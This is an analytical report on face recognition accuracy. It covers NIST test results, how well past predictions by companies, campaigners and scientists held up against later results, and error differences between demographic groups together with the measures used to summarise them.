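Tests on twins provide the clearest evidence of a limit in the software itself. Hanaoka and colleagues tested 1:1 algorithms on 5,938 photographs of 698 pairs of twins. Some photographs came from travel and immigration records, and West Virginia University took the rest at Twins Days festivals between 2010 and 2018. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it falsely matched one in 10,000 pairs of different people of the same sex in a general mugshot population.

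At that threshold, five of the best algorithms falsely matched 99.5% or 99.6% of comparisons between identical twins. They also falsely matched 78% to 85% of comparisons between fraternal twins of the same sex, who share only about half their genes, and 3% to 16% of those between a brother and a sister. The algorithms falsely matched identical twins almost 10,000 times as often as ordinary pairs.

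Algorithms that were more accurate on mugshots were no better at telling same-sex twins apart. A few had low false match rates for identical twins, but only because they were so inaccurate that they also failed to match photographs of the same person. A threshold high enough to separate twins would have rejected genuine users at rates that Hanaoka and colleagues called operationally useless.

The failure to distinguish twins may be a limit of current designs rather than of photographs in general. The researchers pointed to a 2004 patent for a method that could tell twins apart by skin texture, given enough resolution. Many neural networks shrink their input images to run faster, which removes that detail. NIST planned to challenge developers with festival photographs that have at least 500 pixels between the eyes, compared with a median of 42 in the immigration pictures. Klare was less hopeful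 and suggested handling twins through other data about a person, because "metadata works, algos may never".

Even the twins data had faulty labels. Some records listed person A as the twin of B, but B as the twin of C. Some people received a new identifier when they returned to the festival, so software that recognised them appeared to make a false match.

### Tests that ran out of hard cases

A test can also hide differences between algorithms when its threshold is too lenient. In the 1:1 mugshot test of March 2023, Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.23% of pairs and the best one missed 0.21%. The gap was also small in searches of 12 million mugshots when NIST counted only whether the right person came first. Neurotechnology missed 0.13% and the leader missed 0.10%. But when NIST limited false positives to 0.3% of searches, Neurotechnology missed 0.65%, more than five times the leader's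 0.12%.

If a search consists of 12 million separate comparisons, a false positive rate of 0.3% corresponds to a false match rate of about one in four billion, roughly 40,000 times stricter than the 1:1 mugshot test. Klare made the same point using the 2025 results, in which the ten best search algorithms varied far more than the ten best verification algorithms. He recommended that NIST report 1:1 results at false match rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million.

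Public academic benchmarks ran out of hard cases much sooner. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, write that two early deep networks, DeepFace and FaceNet, came close to human performance on benchmark datasets. DeepFace dates from 2014, early in the period when misses in NIST's mugshot searches fell by a factor of 18.

Grother and colleagues considered Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark that researchers commonly used, to be easy. Its score was essentially an equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally common. At that threshold, software with an equal error rate of 1% accepts one in 100 strangers, 10,000 times as many as NIST allows in its one-in-a-million tests.

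A larger academic benchmark, MegaFace, tested searches, but its main measure was how often the right person ranked first. That measure ignored whether the score was high enough to act on, which an agency needs to know when it checks millions of applicants for duplicates. In the mid-2010s, someone judging the technology by these benchmarks could have concluded that there was little left to gain, even though the largest measured improvement in NIST's search tests was under way.

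### How NIST is changing its tests

NIST's plans in April 2025 dealt mainly with the shortage of hard cases. Grother announced three new datasets for the search test and listed changes across the programme:

- lower false match rates
- blurred and degraded images, and more profile and webcam views
- larger galleries, including some that hold several separate records of one person
- infrared images
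- ageing over more than 20 years, and in children

He also planned to turn NIST's test of faces in video into an ongoing evaluation, but had not set a date. Klare had called for this because he believed that errors on unconstrained images were still falling exponentially and that no ongoing test measured the decline. Klare also pointed out that no ongoing benchmark covered the checks banks make when they compare a customer's selfie with an identity document.

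Label errors become a problem again at stricter thresholds. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, a billion comparisons allow only ten false matches, and ten mislabelled pairs would account for all of them. A test designer who moves to a stricter threshold therefore needs cleaner labels as well as more photographs.

In October 2026, Neurotechnology's summary of the 1:1 leaderboard still gave results at one in 100,000 and one in a million, but it no longer listed two tests from 2023, one easy and one hard. The easy test used pairs of visa photographs, and the best miss rate on it had already reached 0.06%. The hard test used "wild" photographs in the style of photojournalism, on which the best algorithm still missed 2.93%.

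Singal reported that month that new entrants to the search test must meet a minimum 1:1 accuracy, but this requirement does not make the test harder for the leaders. In *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow*, Burt (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security and European regulators were also raising their requirements.

### Whether progress has ended

The best 1:1 results improved between March 2023 and October 2026 on every listed test except mugshots taken 12 or more years apart, but most of the gains were small. These are the miss rates that Neurotechnology gives:

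| Photographs | False match rate | Best, March 2023 | Best, October 2026 | Median, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12+ years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa against border | 1 in a million | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa against border, faces turned 45+ degrees | 1 in a million | 0.31% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border | 1 in a million | 0.32% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
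| Border against kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.94% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The kiosk figures may understate the progress because, according to Neurotechnology, the pairs of different people were same-sex in 2026 but random in 2023, and random pairs are easier to tell apart.

The largest gain was on faces turned 45 degrees or more, where misses fell by about 23% in just over three and a half years. At that pace, misses would take nearly ten years to halve. Klare's comparison showed much faster progress, with a more than threefold improvement. His older group ended in April 2022, so some of his gain came before the table begins. He also compared groups of ten algorithms, and a group's results would improve if other developers caught up with a leader who was barely improving. Neurotechnology's misses on turned faces fell from 1.50% to 0.96%, a faster improvement than in the best result.

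Searches for people in profile show a similar pattern. The best algorithm of March 2023 had already reached a rank-one accuracy of 94.8%. Klare cited accuracy of about 95% for several algorithms in April 2025 as a sign of massive progress, but the main change may have been that more developers could reach that level.

Searches at strict thresholds have improved more. NEC's miss rate of 0.07% among 12 million mugshots in early 2025 was 30% to 42% below the best results of March 2023, depending on whether that figure counts misses at rank one or at a strict threshold. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security announced that its errors in searches with border photographs were more than 40% below those of its 2025 submission. The best result from any developer may have improved by less, since this compares IDEMIA with its own earlier work, but the company also took first place in that test.

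Changes of leader are weaker evidence of improvement. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported new leaders in September, whereas Biometric Update had found the top performers largely unchanged between January and March. When the best algorithms are a few hundredths of a percentage point apart, a tiny gain can reorder them. The ranking also depends on the choice of photographs. NIST's table sorts by visa-border errors by default, and in 2025 this put the developer with the second-lowest average error in fifth place.

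Grother tested algorithms on difficult photographs by enrolling a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searching for it with old and awkward pictures of himself. With 15 algorithms from about 2023, some pictures in which he wore sunglasses or had turned his head by 60 degrees brought up the portrait first and with a high score. With ten algorithms in 2026, a full profile did too. One face can't yield an error rate, and he used different pictures each time, but the results fit the view that software is still improving outside the conditions in which the mugshot test has stalled. Even so, one picture didn't bring up his portrait in the top 50 candidates, and only one algorithm found it from another picture, at rank 15.

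## Past predictions of accuracy compared with results

Companies, campaigners and scientists have made public predictions about face recognition since at least 2001, and later tests show how most of those predictions turned out. They fall into four kinds, which have to be checked in different ways.

A target is a result that people set out to achieve, usually with funding and data to help them. They meet or miss it under the conditions they wrote down, but meeting it doesn't prove that anyone could have forecast it. A sales claim is a supplier's statement of what its product can do, and the right test is an independent trial in the setting the supplier described. An expert's expectation is a judgement about future results, and nobody can score it properly unless it names a measure, a date and the size of the change. A mechanical extrapolation continues a past trend by a fixed rule, so anyone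 who applies the rule to the same data gets the same number.

For small error rates, the most useful way to score a forecast is to divide the predicted rate by the actual one. A forecast of 3.2% against a result of 0.2% is off by only three percentage points, but an agency that relied on it would have planned for 16 times as many misses as occurred.

### Airport and street surveillance from 2001 to 2003

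Visionics, the New Jersey company that made the FaceIt software, published a plan for finding terrorists in airports on 24 September 2001. The press release, reproduced in McCullagh's *Visionics facecam firm says tech is perfect for airports* (2001), described networked cameras and databases as a "protective shield". In May 2002 the phrase appeared as "nationwide shield" in Arthur's *Face checking software fails airports*. Neither version includes an error rate that could be compared with results.

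At a Senate hearing that November, Joseph Atick, the company's chief executive, said that "60 to 90 percent of terrorists will be spotted" at checkpoints, with a very low false alarm rate (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Biometric Identifiers and the Modern Face of Terror*, 2002). He based this on the company's own benchmarks and said he had allowed for the poor quality of the FBI's photographs. He added in his written statement that the code FaceIt computed for each face "does not change with age, lighting or viewing conditions". Joanna Lau, founder of the rival supplier Viisage, warned at the same hearing against over-promising.

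Atick's statement also listed Tampa, Florida, among the places where FaceIt had brought significant benefits, but Tampa's police had stopped using it three months earlier. Jay Stanley and Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposed the technology, obtained the police logs. Their report, *Drawing a Blank* (2002), said that the software had never correctly identified anyone in the street. On four days in July 2001 it raised 14 alarms, all false, and in two cases the person and the suspect were of different sexes. The police said they had suspended its use because a redistricting had left new officers in need of training.

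The logs are good evidence about false alarms but poor evidence about misses, because nobody knew how many wanted people had walked past. Operators had to zoom in on each face by hand, which limited how many they could capture. One Friday night they captured 457 faces in a district that typically drew about 125,000 visitors, so even perfect software would have had less than a 0.4% chance of identifying a given suspect.

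Airport trials in early 2002 came closer to a fair test, because volunteers whose photographs were on the list walked through real checkpoints. The Palm Beach County Department of Airports' *Facial Recognition System Test (Phase I) Summary* (2002) covers the first four weeks of a trial in which 15 employees tested Visionics software with a list of 250 photographs. The software matched the volunteers in 455 of 958 attempts, or 47%. It did much worse when they turned their heads 15 to 30 degrees or wore glasses, and it needed strong directional lighting. These results contradict Atick's written claim about viewing conditions.

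At Boston's Logan Airport, 40 employees tried to get past two face recognition systems, one from Viisage and one from Identix, which merged with Visionics in 2002. *Airport anti-terror systems flub tests* (Willing, 2003) reported that the systems detected the employees 153 times and missed them 96 times, a success rate of 61%.

Palm Beach's results therefore fell short of Atick's range, and the combined results of two suppliers at Logan barely reached the bottom of it. Both trials were also easier than the task he had described. The volunteers were not trying to hide, and Logan replaced its first set of photographs because they were blurred. The results would probably have been worse with the FBI's pictures.

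"Very low" is too vague a prediction of the false alarm rate to score. At Palm Beach, about 0.4% of face captures set off a false alarm, or roughly 40 a day at one checkpoint. The system captured each person about twice, so about 0.8% of people set off a false alarm, which Arthur rounded to 1%. A real watch list would have produced many more false alarms. If the 250 comparisons for each capture were independent, the false match rate was about 1.6 in 100,000, and a list of 5,000 people at the same threshold would have produced about 770 false alarms a day.

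The evidence on false alarms at Logan airport is inconsistent. Kiosk Marketplace's *ACLU* (2003) reported three false matches in total, but the ACLU quoted the airport's contractor as calling the number of false alarms "excessive" and recommending at least two operators for each workstation. The total of three may include only mistakes about volunteers.

Frances Zelazny, the Visionics spokeswoman, replied to critics by asking Arthur whether a system that caught nine of the 19 hijackers of 11 September would have been a failure. Her point was reasonable, since a detection rate near 50% could be valuable, but the system could detect only people on its watch list. In his statement to the Senate, Atick named two hijackers whom the FBI was already seeking and a third known to the French authorities, though he suspected there were more.

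The ACLU's comparison was also unfair. In the ACLU's *Flaws in Face-Recognition at Palm Beach Airport* (2002), Steinhardt called the software "less accurate than a coin toss". Tossing a coin for each passenger would have stopped half of them, whereas the software had to identify the right person among 250 and raise no alarm for nearly everyone else.

The sceptics' predictions had mixed results. The ACLU (2001) called airport face recognition ineffective in October 2001, before the trials, and results over the next two years supported that view. Tampa ended its programme in August 2003 without a match, and Viisage's new chief executive conceded that the technology had not lived up to the hype. Steinhardt then went further, saying there was "no guarantee that face-recognition technology will ever work" and that the concept might be fundamentally flawed. Because he hedged, he was not strictly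 wrong, but the 2006 tests would have surprised anyone who had planned on that basis.

### The tenfold target for 2006

The Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a development project that ran from May 2004 to March 2006 according to NIST, aimed to cut errors by "an order of magnitude" from the best results of 2002. In *Preliminary Face Recognition Grand Challenge Results*, Phillips, Flynn and colleagues defined this as reducing misses from 20% to 2% at a false accept rate of 0.1%, as measured in FRVT 2006. They gave researchers 50,000 images and encouraged them to use high-resolution photographs, several photographs per person, or three-dimensional scans.

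By January 2005, 19 groups had returned scores. When comparing one high-resolution photograph with another, the best group verified 99% of people and the median result was 91%. The organisers cautioned that the groups had run the software themselves, but judged that "the goals are likely to be met". This expert forecast specified a measure, a date and a size, and it turned out to be right.

Whether the 2006 results met the target depends on the photographs used. The best miss rate was 1% on new high-resolution pictures, well within the target. On the visa photographs used for the 20% baseline, it was 2.6%, an eightfold improvement that fell slightly short. The organisers had fixed the operating point but not the choice of photographs, so their claim of success was fair under their own rules.

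In Route Fifty's *We can see clearly now* (2007), Jonathon Phillips said "we have met the goal here" but left agencies to decide whether the numbers met their own goals. Patrick Flynn, a fellow investigator, pointed out that the result applied to cooperative people in controlled conditions. Police photographs proved much harder to match in 2010.

### Expert expectations from 2018 to 2022

In April 2018, Patrick Grother and IDEMIA's Brian Martin said face recognition was improving at the speed of Moore's Law, "if not faster", according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The quoted wording is the reporter's paraphrase, and it describes the pace at the time rather than a forecast.

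The natural way to check it is to compare halving times. If the miss rate goes from E₀ to E₁ in t years, then

halving time = t × ln 2 / ln(E₀/E₁).

Between October 2013 and June 2018, misses in mugshot searches halved about every 13 months at rank one and every 22 months at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. The remark therefore described past progress accurately, but it would have failed as a forecast. Halving every two years would have taken NEC's corrected rank-one miss rate from 0.13% in late 2018 to about 0.03% by March 2023, when the best reported result was 0.10%. NIST similarly said in November 2018 that the software was "improving at an increasing rate", just before the rate of improvement began to drop.

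In July 2019, NIST staff said they expected mugshot errors to fall by a factor of three in the next results, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and DHS Biometric Technology Center expecting significant accuracy gains*, which relied on a FedScoop report. ExecutiveGov reported the expected drop as "about a factor of 3" in the coming months, on top of the gains up to 2018. Neither article names an operating point, and how accurate the prediction was depends on which one is used.

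The update NIST published that September covered software from October 2018. Compared with June 2018, the best rank-one miss rate had fallen by a factor of 1.5, or 2.1 after NIST corrected the data. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the best miss rate was 5.8%, compared with 10.7% for a leading algorithm in June, a factor of 1.8. Only individual companies improved by more. NEC's misses fell more than threefold at that false positive rate and tenfold at rank one, while Microsoft's rank-one result got slightly worse. If the staff meant the best available software, they were too optimistic.

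NIST's staff may not have been forecasting. Developers had submitted the software nine months before the staff spoke, so NIST probably already had at least some of the results. If it did, the staff's expectation shouldn't count as evidence that experts can predict progress.

Brendan Klare made the case for continued rapid gains in two talks. In *Edge Cases in Automated Face Recognition* (Klare, 2021), he titled a slide "Exponential Accuracy Improvements" and asked on it whether face recognition was becoming solved. In *The Pros and Cons of Face Recognition* (Klare, 2022), he said misses had fallen "~ 50x across the industry" over five years, at a false match rate of one in a million. His only prediction was "more improvements to come", which came true but gave no number, so almost any result would have satisfied it. He also warned that twins, spoofing and cosmetics would remain difficult.

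In his 2025 talk, Klare did what few forecasters do and checked whether the exponential reductions he had described at the previous conference were "still occurring." They were no longer occurring on mugshots.

### Testing the trend line

Mechanical extrapolation is easier to assess than the experts' predictions, because most of the experts gave no numbers. The halving times below vary enormously. They come from the miss rates for leading software and, from 2017, from Klare's two comparisons.

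| Period | Test | Change in misses | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1997 | 1:1, FERET photographs | 79% to 54% | 7.3 years |
| 1997–2002 | 1:1, FERET then visa photographs | 54% to 20% | 3.5 years |
| 2002–2006 | 1:1, visa photographs | 20% to 2.6% | 1.4 years |
| 2006–2010 | 1:1, visa photographs | 2.6% to 0.3% | 1.3 years |
| 2010–2014 | Mugshot search | 5% to 4% | 12.4 years |
| 2014–2018 | Mugshot search | 4% to 0.2% | 0.9 years |
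| 2017–2022 | 1:1, FMR one in a million | about 50-fold fall | 0.9 years |
| 2022–2025 | 1:1, faces turned 45+ degrees | over 3-fold fall | under 1.9 years |
| 2022–2025 | 1:1, visa against border | 1.5-fold fall | 5.1 years |
| 2022–2025 | 1:1, border kiosk | 1.3-fold fall | 7.9 years |
| 2022–2025 | 1:1, mugshots | little or none | – |

In NIST's tests of mugshot searches, the miss rate fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014, a drop of one fifth. Someone who expected the same proportional drop over the next four years would have forecast 4% × 0.8 = 3.2% for 2018. The actual rate was 0.2%, so the forecast would have been 16 times too high. The original 2010 evaluation gave a miss rate of 8% instead of 5%. Using that figure lowers the forecast to 2%, which is still ten times too high.

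Extending Klare's trend in November 2022, by contrast, would have produced a forecast that was far too optimistic. A fiftyfold fall in five years implies a fall of 50^(3/5), or about tenfold, in the next three. Klare's 2025 comparison shows a fall by a factor of between one and three, depending on the photographs.

The 2022 figure covers the whole industry, while the 2025 figure compares newer leading algorithms with earlier leading ones, so the exact size of the forecast's error is uncertain. Progress was clearly slower than forecast, though. The best miss rate for matching visa photographs against border photographs fell from 0.16% in March 2023 to 0.14% in October 2026, when the old trend would have taken it to about 0.01%.

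Two striking failures could give a misleading impression of extrapolation in general, so the next table applies the same rule to every period with figures. It continues each trend at its own halving time and compares the result with a forecast of no change.

| Trend used | Year forecast | Predicted misses | Actual misses | Error of the trend | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
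| 1993–1997 | 2002 | 34% | 20% | 1.7 times too high | 2.7 times too high |
| 1997–2002 | 2006 | 9% | 2.6% | 3.5 times too high | 7.7 times too high |
| 2002–2006 | 2010 | 0.34% | 0.3% | 1.1 times too high | 8.7 times too high |
| 2010–2014 | 2018 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 16 times too high | 20 times too high |
| 2017–2022 | 2025 | a tenth of the 2022 rate | a third of it to all of it | 3 to 10 times too low | up to about 3 times too high |

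The trend forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in the first four cases, and no better, or much worse, in the fifth. The only accurate one, for 2010, came from the only period in which NIST used the same photographs at all three dates. The first two rows span the switch from FERET to visa photographs, so part of their error comes from that change. Five cases are too few for a reliable average, but the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three and a half, which is large for only three to five years.

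A forecaster in 2022 who had studied the errors in earlier forecasts might have done even worse. All four trends up to 2018 had underestimated progress, so the obvious correction was to predict a fall of more than tenfold.

### What would have improved the forecasts

The 2014 forecast failed because the method changed, and there were public signs of the change. In 2012 a deep convolutional network won the ImageNet competition, a test of recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. In 2014 DeepFace achieved near-human scores on public photographs of faces. NIST's 2014 report evaluated software from October 2013, too early to reflect much of this progress. Readers of the report who also followed neural network research had good reason to doubt a halving time of 12 years.

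An earlier sign came from the Grand Challenge. Phillips and colleagues reported how one researcher's method improved with more training images:

| Training images | Misses, controlled lighting | Misses, uncontrolled lighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 13% | 36% |
| 3,194 | 10% | 30% |
| 6,388 | 8% | 24% |

Each doubling of the data removed roughly a fifth of the misses, with no sign of levelling off. If that had continued for ten more doublings, to about 6.5 million images, misses would have fallen to around a ninth of their level. Training sets had a lot of room to grow, since the largest standard one in the literature before this project had 501 images.

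This is easy to overrate in hindsight. The simpler eigenface method in the same paper got worse when its training set grew from 4,096 images to 8,192, so more data helped only with the right method, and nobody in 2006 knew which method that would be. Three-dimensional scans looked at least as promising. The best group used them to verify 97% of people only three months after the first large set of scans came out, but the breakthrough after 2013 came from ordinary photographs. A forecaster who expected a breakthrough from every promising result would have been wrong several times.

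A longer record would not have given the forecaster of 2014 a reliable rule either. The miss rate on visa photographs had halved about every 1.3 years from 2002 to 2010. Applying that pace to the 8% miss rate for mugshots in 2010 gives 0.12% for 2018, within a factor of two of the 0.23% that NIST measured on its older mugshot set. But the same rule gives 1% for 2014, when the actual rate was about 4%. The rule came close in 2018 by luck, and choosing it now for that reason would be hindsight.

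It is fairer to ask what someone should have predicted from what was public at the time. In 2014, that was probably a wide range of error rates. Extending the slow trend could have given the upper end, and extending the pace on visa photographs could have given a lower end well below 1%. Public face benchmarks couldn't have narrowed the range much, because they were far easier than NIST's searches.

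The 2022 forecast would have benefited most from treating each type of photograph separately and checking whether the test could measure the predicted improvement. The best miss rate on mugshots was 0.21% in March 2023. A tenfold fall would have brought it to about 0.02%, which is possible only if fewer than one in 5,000 pairs labeled as the same person is labeled wrongly. Klare had raised this problem himself. In 2021 he compared measuring accuracy on uncleaned test sets to using "broken rulers", and in 2022 he said that wrong labels were more common than most agencies would like to believe.

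Separate forecasts would have allowed for the larger gains on turned faces, but they might still have missed how small the gains were on border kiosk photographs, which also left plenty of room for improvement. Error rates can fall quickly only where there is room for improvement, but that room doesn't guarantee a fast decline.

The surviving predictions are also a biased sample. Much of the evidence about the early trials is public because the ACLU used open-records requests to look for failures. When Visionics disputed its account, the ACLU invited the company to publish any independent findings it had, without selecting among them. Willing reported similar results from smaller trials in Fresno and Dallas/Fort Worth, which makes it less likely that Palm Beach and Logan were unusual. But the Transportation Security Administration had not released the results of its own tests of airport security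 technology, and newspapers had little reason to report modest predictions that came true.

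## Differences in error between demographic groups

The miss rates behind those forecasts are averages over everyone in a test set, and an average can fall while the software still makes far more mistakes on some groups than on others. NIST uses the term "demographic differential" for a difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age, race, or region of birth. It prefers this term to "bias", which has several other meanings in statistics and engineering.

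People disagreed about whether these differences would disappear as the software improved. Judging who was right requires separating misses from false matches, because their rates differ between groups for different reasons.

### Why misses differ

Poor photography causes misses, and it can affect one group more than another. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's web page of results on the subject, gives two examples. Lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people makes their heads look tilted.

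*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) provides good evidence that photography contributes to these differences. It tested software on mugshots and border-crossing pictures. Police take mugshots with equipment standardised to produce good pictures of people of all races, and on those the miss rates were lowest for black and white Americans. On the poorer border pictures, miss rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. The two sets contain different populations, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the reversal is hard to explain by the software alone. Photography doesn't explain everything either, since Asian and American Indian people had higher miss rates even on the standardised mugshots.

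### Why false matches differ

False matches can occur even with good photographs. An algorithm may give higher similarity scores to photographs of two different people when both are from one group than when both are from another. This can happen if the network was trained on too few faces from the first group to learn to tell them apart well. In December 2025, NIST attributed these differences to a lack of diverse training data and to developers not training their algorithms to equalise false positive rates.

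Nearly all systems apply one threshold to everybody, so differences in scores between groups lead to differences in errors. A system usually can't adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph, because that person's identity is unknown.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and that group B's scores are 10 points higher than group A's. If μ is the average score for pairs of different people and T is the threshold, then

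FMR = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/10),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, different people | 30 | 40 |
| Average score, same person | 95 | 105 |
| FMR at a threshold of 70 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 |
| FNMR at a threshold of 70 | 0.62% | 0.02% |
| FMR at a threshold of 80 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| FNMR at a threshold of 80 | 6.7% | 0.62% |

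At a threshold of 70, the software falsely matches strangers in group B 43 times as often as strangers in group A. Group B also has fewer misses, so anyone who looked only at misses would conclude that the software works better for group B. Grother and colleagues complained in 2019 that most reports did this. They also criticised academic studies for comparing groups at the same false match rate, because that gives each group its own threshold and hides the difference in false matches.

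Raising the threshold to 80 would give group B the false match rate that group A had before, but group A's misses would increase about elevenfold. Both groups' false match rates would be far lower, though the ratio between them would grow from 43 to about 110.

In a search, these differences grow with the gallery. In an example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 of the women and eight of the men get a false match, although women make up only a fifth of the gallery. NIST uses this example to answer people who dismissed its 2019 findings because the rates were all tiny.

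Some search algorithms instead adjust each score according to the same photograph's other scores against the gallery. If a face resembles many enrolled people, the algorithm can lower that face's scores, which may even out false positives between groups. Testers therefore have to measure search algorithms separately instead of inferring their behaviour from 1:1 results.

Who is harmed by errors depends on how the system is used. At a stadium that scans tens of thousands of people a day against a watch list, nearly everyone scanned is not on the list, and a group with a high false positive rate gets most of the wrongful stops. At a pharmacy that verifies customers' identities before handing over drugs, nearly everyone is who they claim to be, and a false match mainly hurts the pharmacist by letting an impostor defraud them.

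### What NIST found in 2002 and 2019

In the 2002 test, Phillips and colleagues found that the leading systems identified men more often than women, by six to nine percentage points. Age made a bigger difference. The systems identified 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42, and accuracy rose by about five points with each decade of age up to 63. These are rates of successful searches, so they reflect misses but not false matches. All the photographs came from Mexican visa applicants, so the test couldn't compare people from different parts of the world.

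For the much broader 2019 report, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, border-crossing pictures, and pictures from applications for visas and immigration benefits. Only the mugshots had race recorded. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

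Miss rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, whereas false positive rates often differed by a factor of ten to more than 100. On the high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. On mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men, though sex had a smaller effect than race. Children and the elderly had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

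Several algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern and had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This is the report's main evidence that training data matters, since Chinese developers probably trained on more East Asian faces. The evidence is indirect because NIST doesn't see the training sets. A shortage of training examples is also a less obvious explanation for women's higher rates, since photographs of women are not scarce.

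The search results were more mixed. False positives were more common for African American women in searches of 1.6 million mugshots, but some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable difference between groups. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) quotes NIST's remark that the most equitable search algorithms "also rank among the most accurate".

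The Security Industry Association, a trade body, emphasised that side of the report, writing that the technology worked "far more effectively across racial and other demographic groups" than the public had been led to believe (SIA, 2020). That was a fair description of misses and of the best search algorithms, but a poor one of false positives in most of the software that NIST tested.

### Gender Shades

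Part of what the public had heard came from research on a technology other than face recognition. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The highest error rate among the products was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

A gender classifier assigns a single photograph to one of the categories its developer built in, whereas face recognition compares two photographs and has no built-in categories for particular people. Grother and colleagues noted that writers had widely cited studies of gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition, which those studies hadn't tested. *Gender Shades* is good evidence that commercial face software could work much worse for one group than for another and still reach the market. But its 34.7% figure is an error rate for gender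 classification, not a miss rate or a false match rate, so it doesn't belong on a trend line with NIST's results.

### How to measure a gap

By 2022, NIST had so many error rates for different groups that it needed a way to summarise them, so it published a draft report on possible measures. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that bias had decreased as developers worked on it, but that it was hard to say by how much.

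According to Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, NIST described in that report a threshold at which Polish men aged 35 to 50 had a false match rate of one in 25,000. At the same threshold, Nigerian women aged 65 and over had a rate of about one in 35, roughly 700 times as high.

Whether the gap between two groups' error rates has shrunk can depend on whether one subtracts the rates or divides them. Suppose an algorithm misses 3% of one group and 1% of another, and its successor misses 0.3% and 0.1%. The difference has fallen from two percentage points to 0.2, but the first group's miss rate is still three times the second's. Someone who predicted that better accuracy would close the gap and someone who predicted that it would persist could both cite these numbers.

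The percentage-point difference between groups' error rates is more useful than the ratio for estimating how many people a system will inconvenience, but the ratio is a better guide to whether developers have fixed whatever caused the disparity.

If the owner of a system upgrades the software but keeps the same overall false match rate, the gap in false match rates between groups doesn't shrink in percentage points unless the new algorithm also treats the groups more evenly. However, the upgrade does let the owner raise the threshold without missing many more genuine matches.

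NIST also uses several measures that reduce a set of rates to one number. One is the worst group's rate divided by the best group's. Another is the worst rate divided by the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n rates. A third is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe income inequality. It is half the average difference between two groups' rates, divided by the mean rate, and runs from 0 when all groups have the same rate towards 1 when one group has all the errors.

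These measures can disagree, as they do for two invented algorithms tested on four groups:

| | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million, by group | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 4, 4, 4, 20 |
| Worst rate divided by best | 10 | 5 |
| Worst rate divided by geometric mean | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Algorithm X looks less fair than algorithm Y by the first measure because its rate for one group is unusually low, but it looks fairer by the other two because its worst group is close to the rest. Its worst group also has half as many false matches as algorithm Y's, which would probably matter more to the people in that group.

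All three measures ignore the overall level of error. An algorithm that missed 5% of every group would get a perfect score, while one that missed between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on the group, would not, even though the second would be better for everyone. The ratio of worst to best also becomes unstable when the best group has almost no errors, because a few false matches can change it severalfold.

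*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) found two earlier proposals for measuring fairness hard to interpret when applied to real error rates, and suggested a measure based on the Gini coefficient instead. Researchers still disagree. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) presented research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which concluded that no single measure is reliable. A supplier that advertises the fairest algorithm may therefore just have chosen the measure that favours its product.

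### The 2025 table

NIST responded by publishing many measures side by side. Its table of 1:1 algorithms, last updated in March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST compares high-quality portraits of different people within the same group, and sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of three in 100,000. For each algorithm, the table gives the rates for the best and worst groups, several summary measures, and separate ratios for region, sex and age.

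For misses, NIST compares airport immigration pictures with good portraits, at a threshold set for an overall false match rate of one in 100,000. The best and worst miss rates are for regions only. The worst-to-best ratios for misses and for false matches are therefore not directly comparable. The highest and lowest rates among 50 narrow groups, such as women over 65 from one region, will nearly always be further apart than those among a few broad groups. Part of the contrast in the table comes from this choice of groups, though the 2019 report also found a large contrast between countries.

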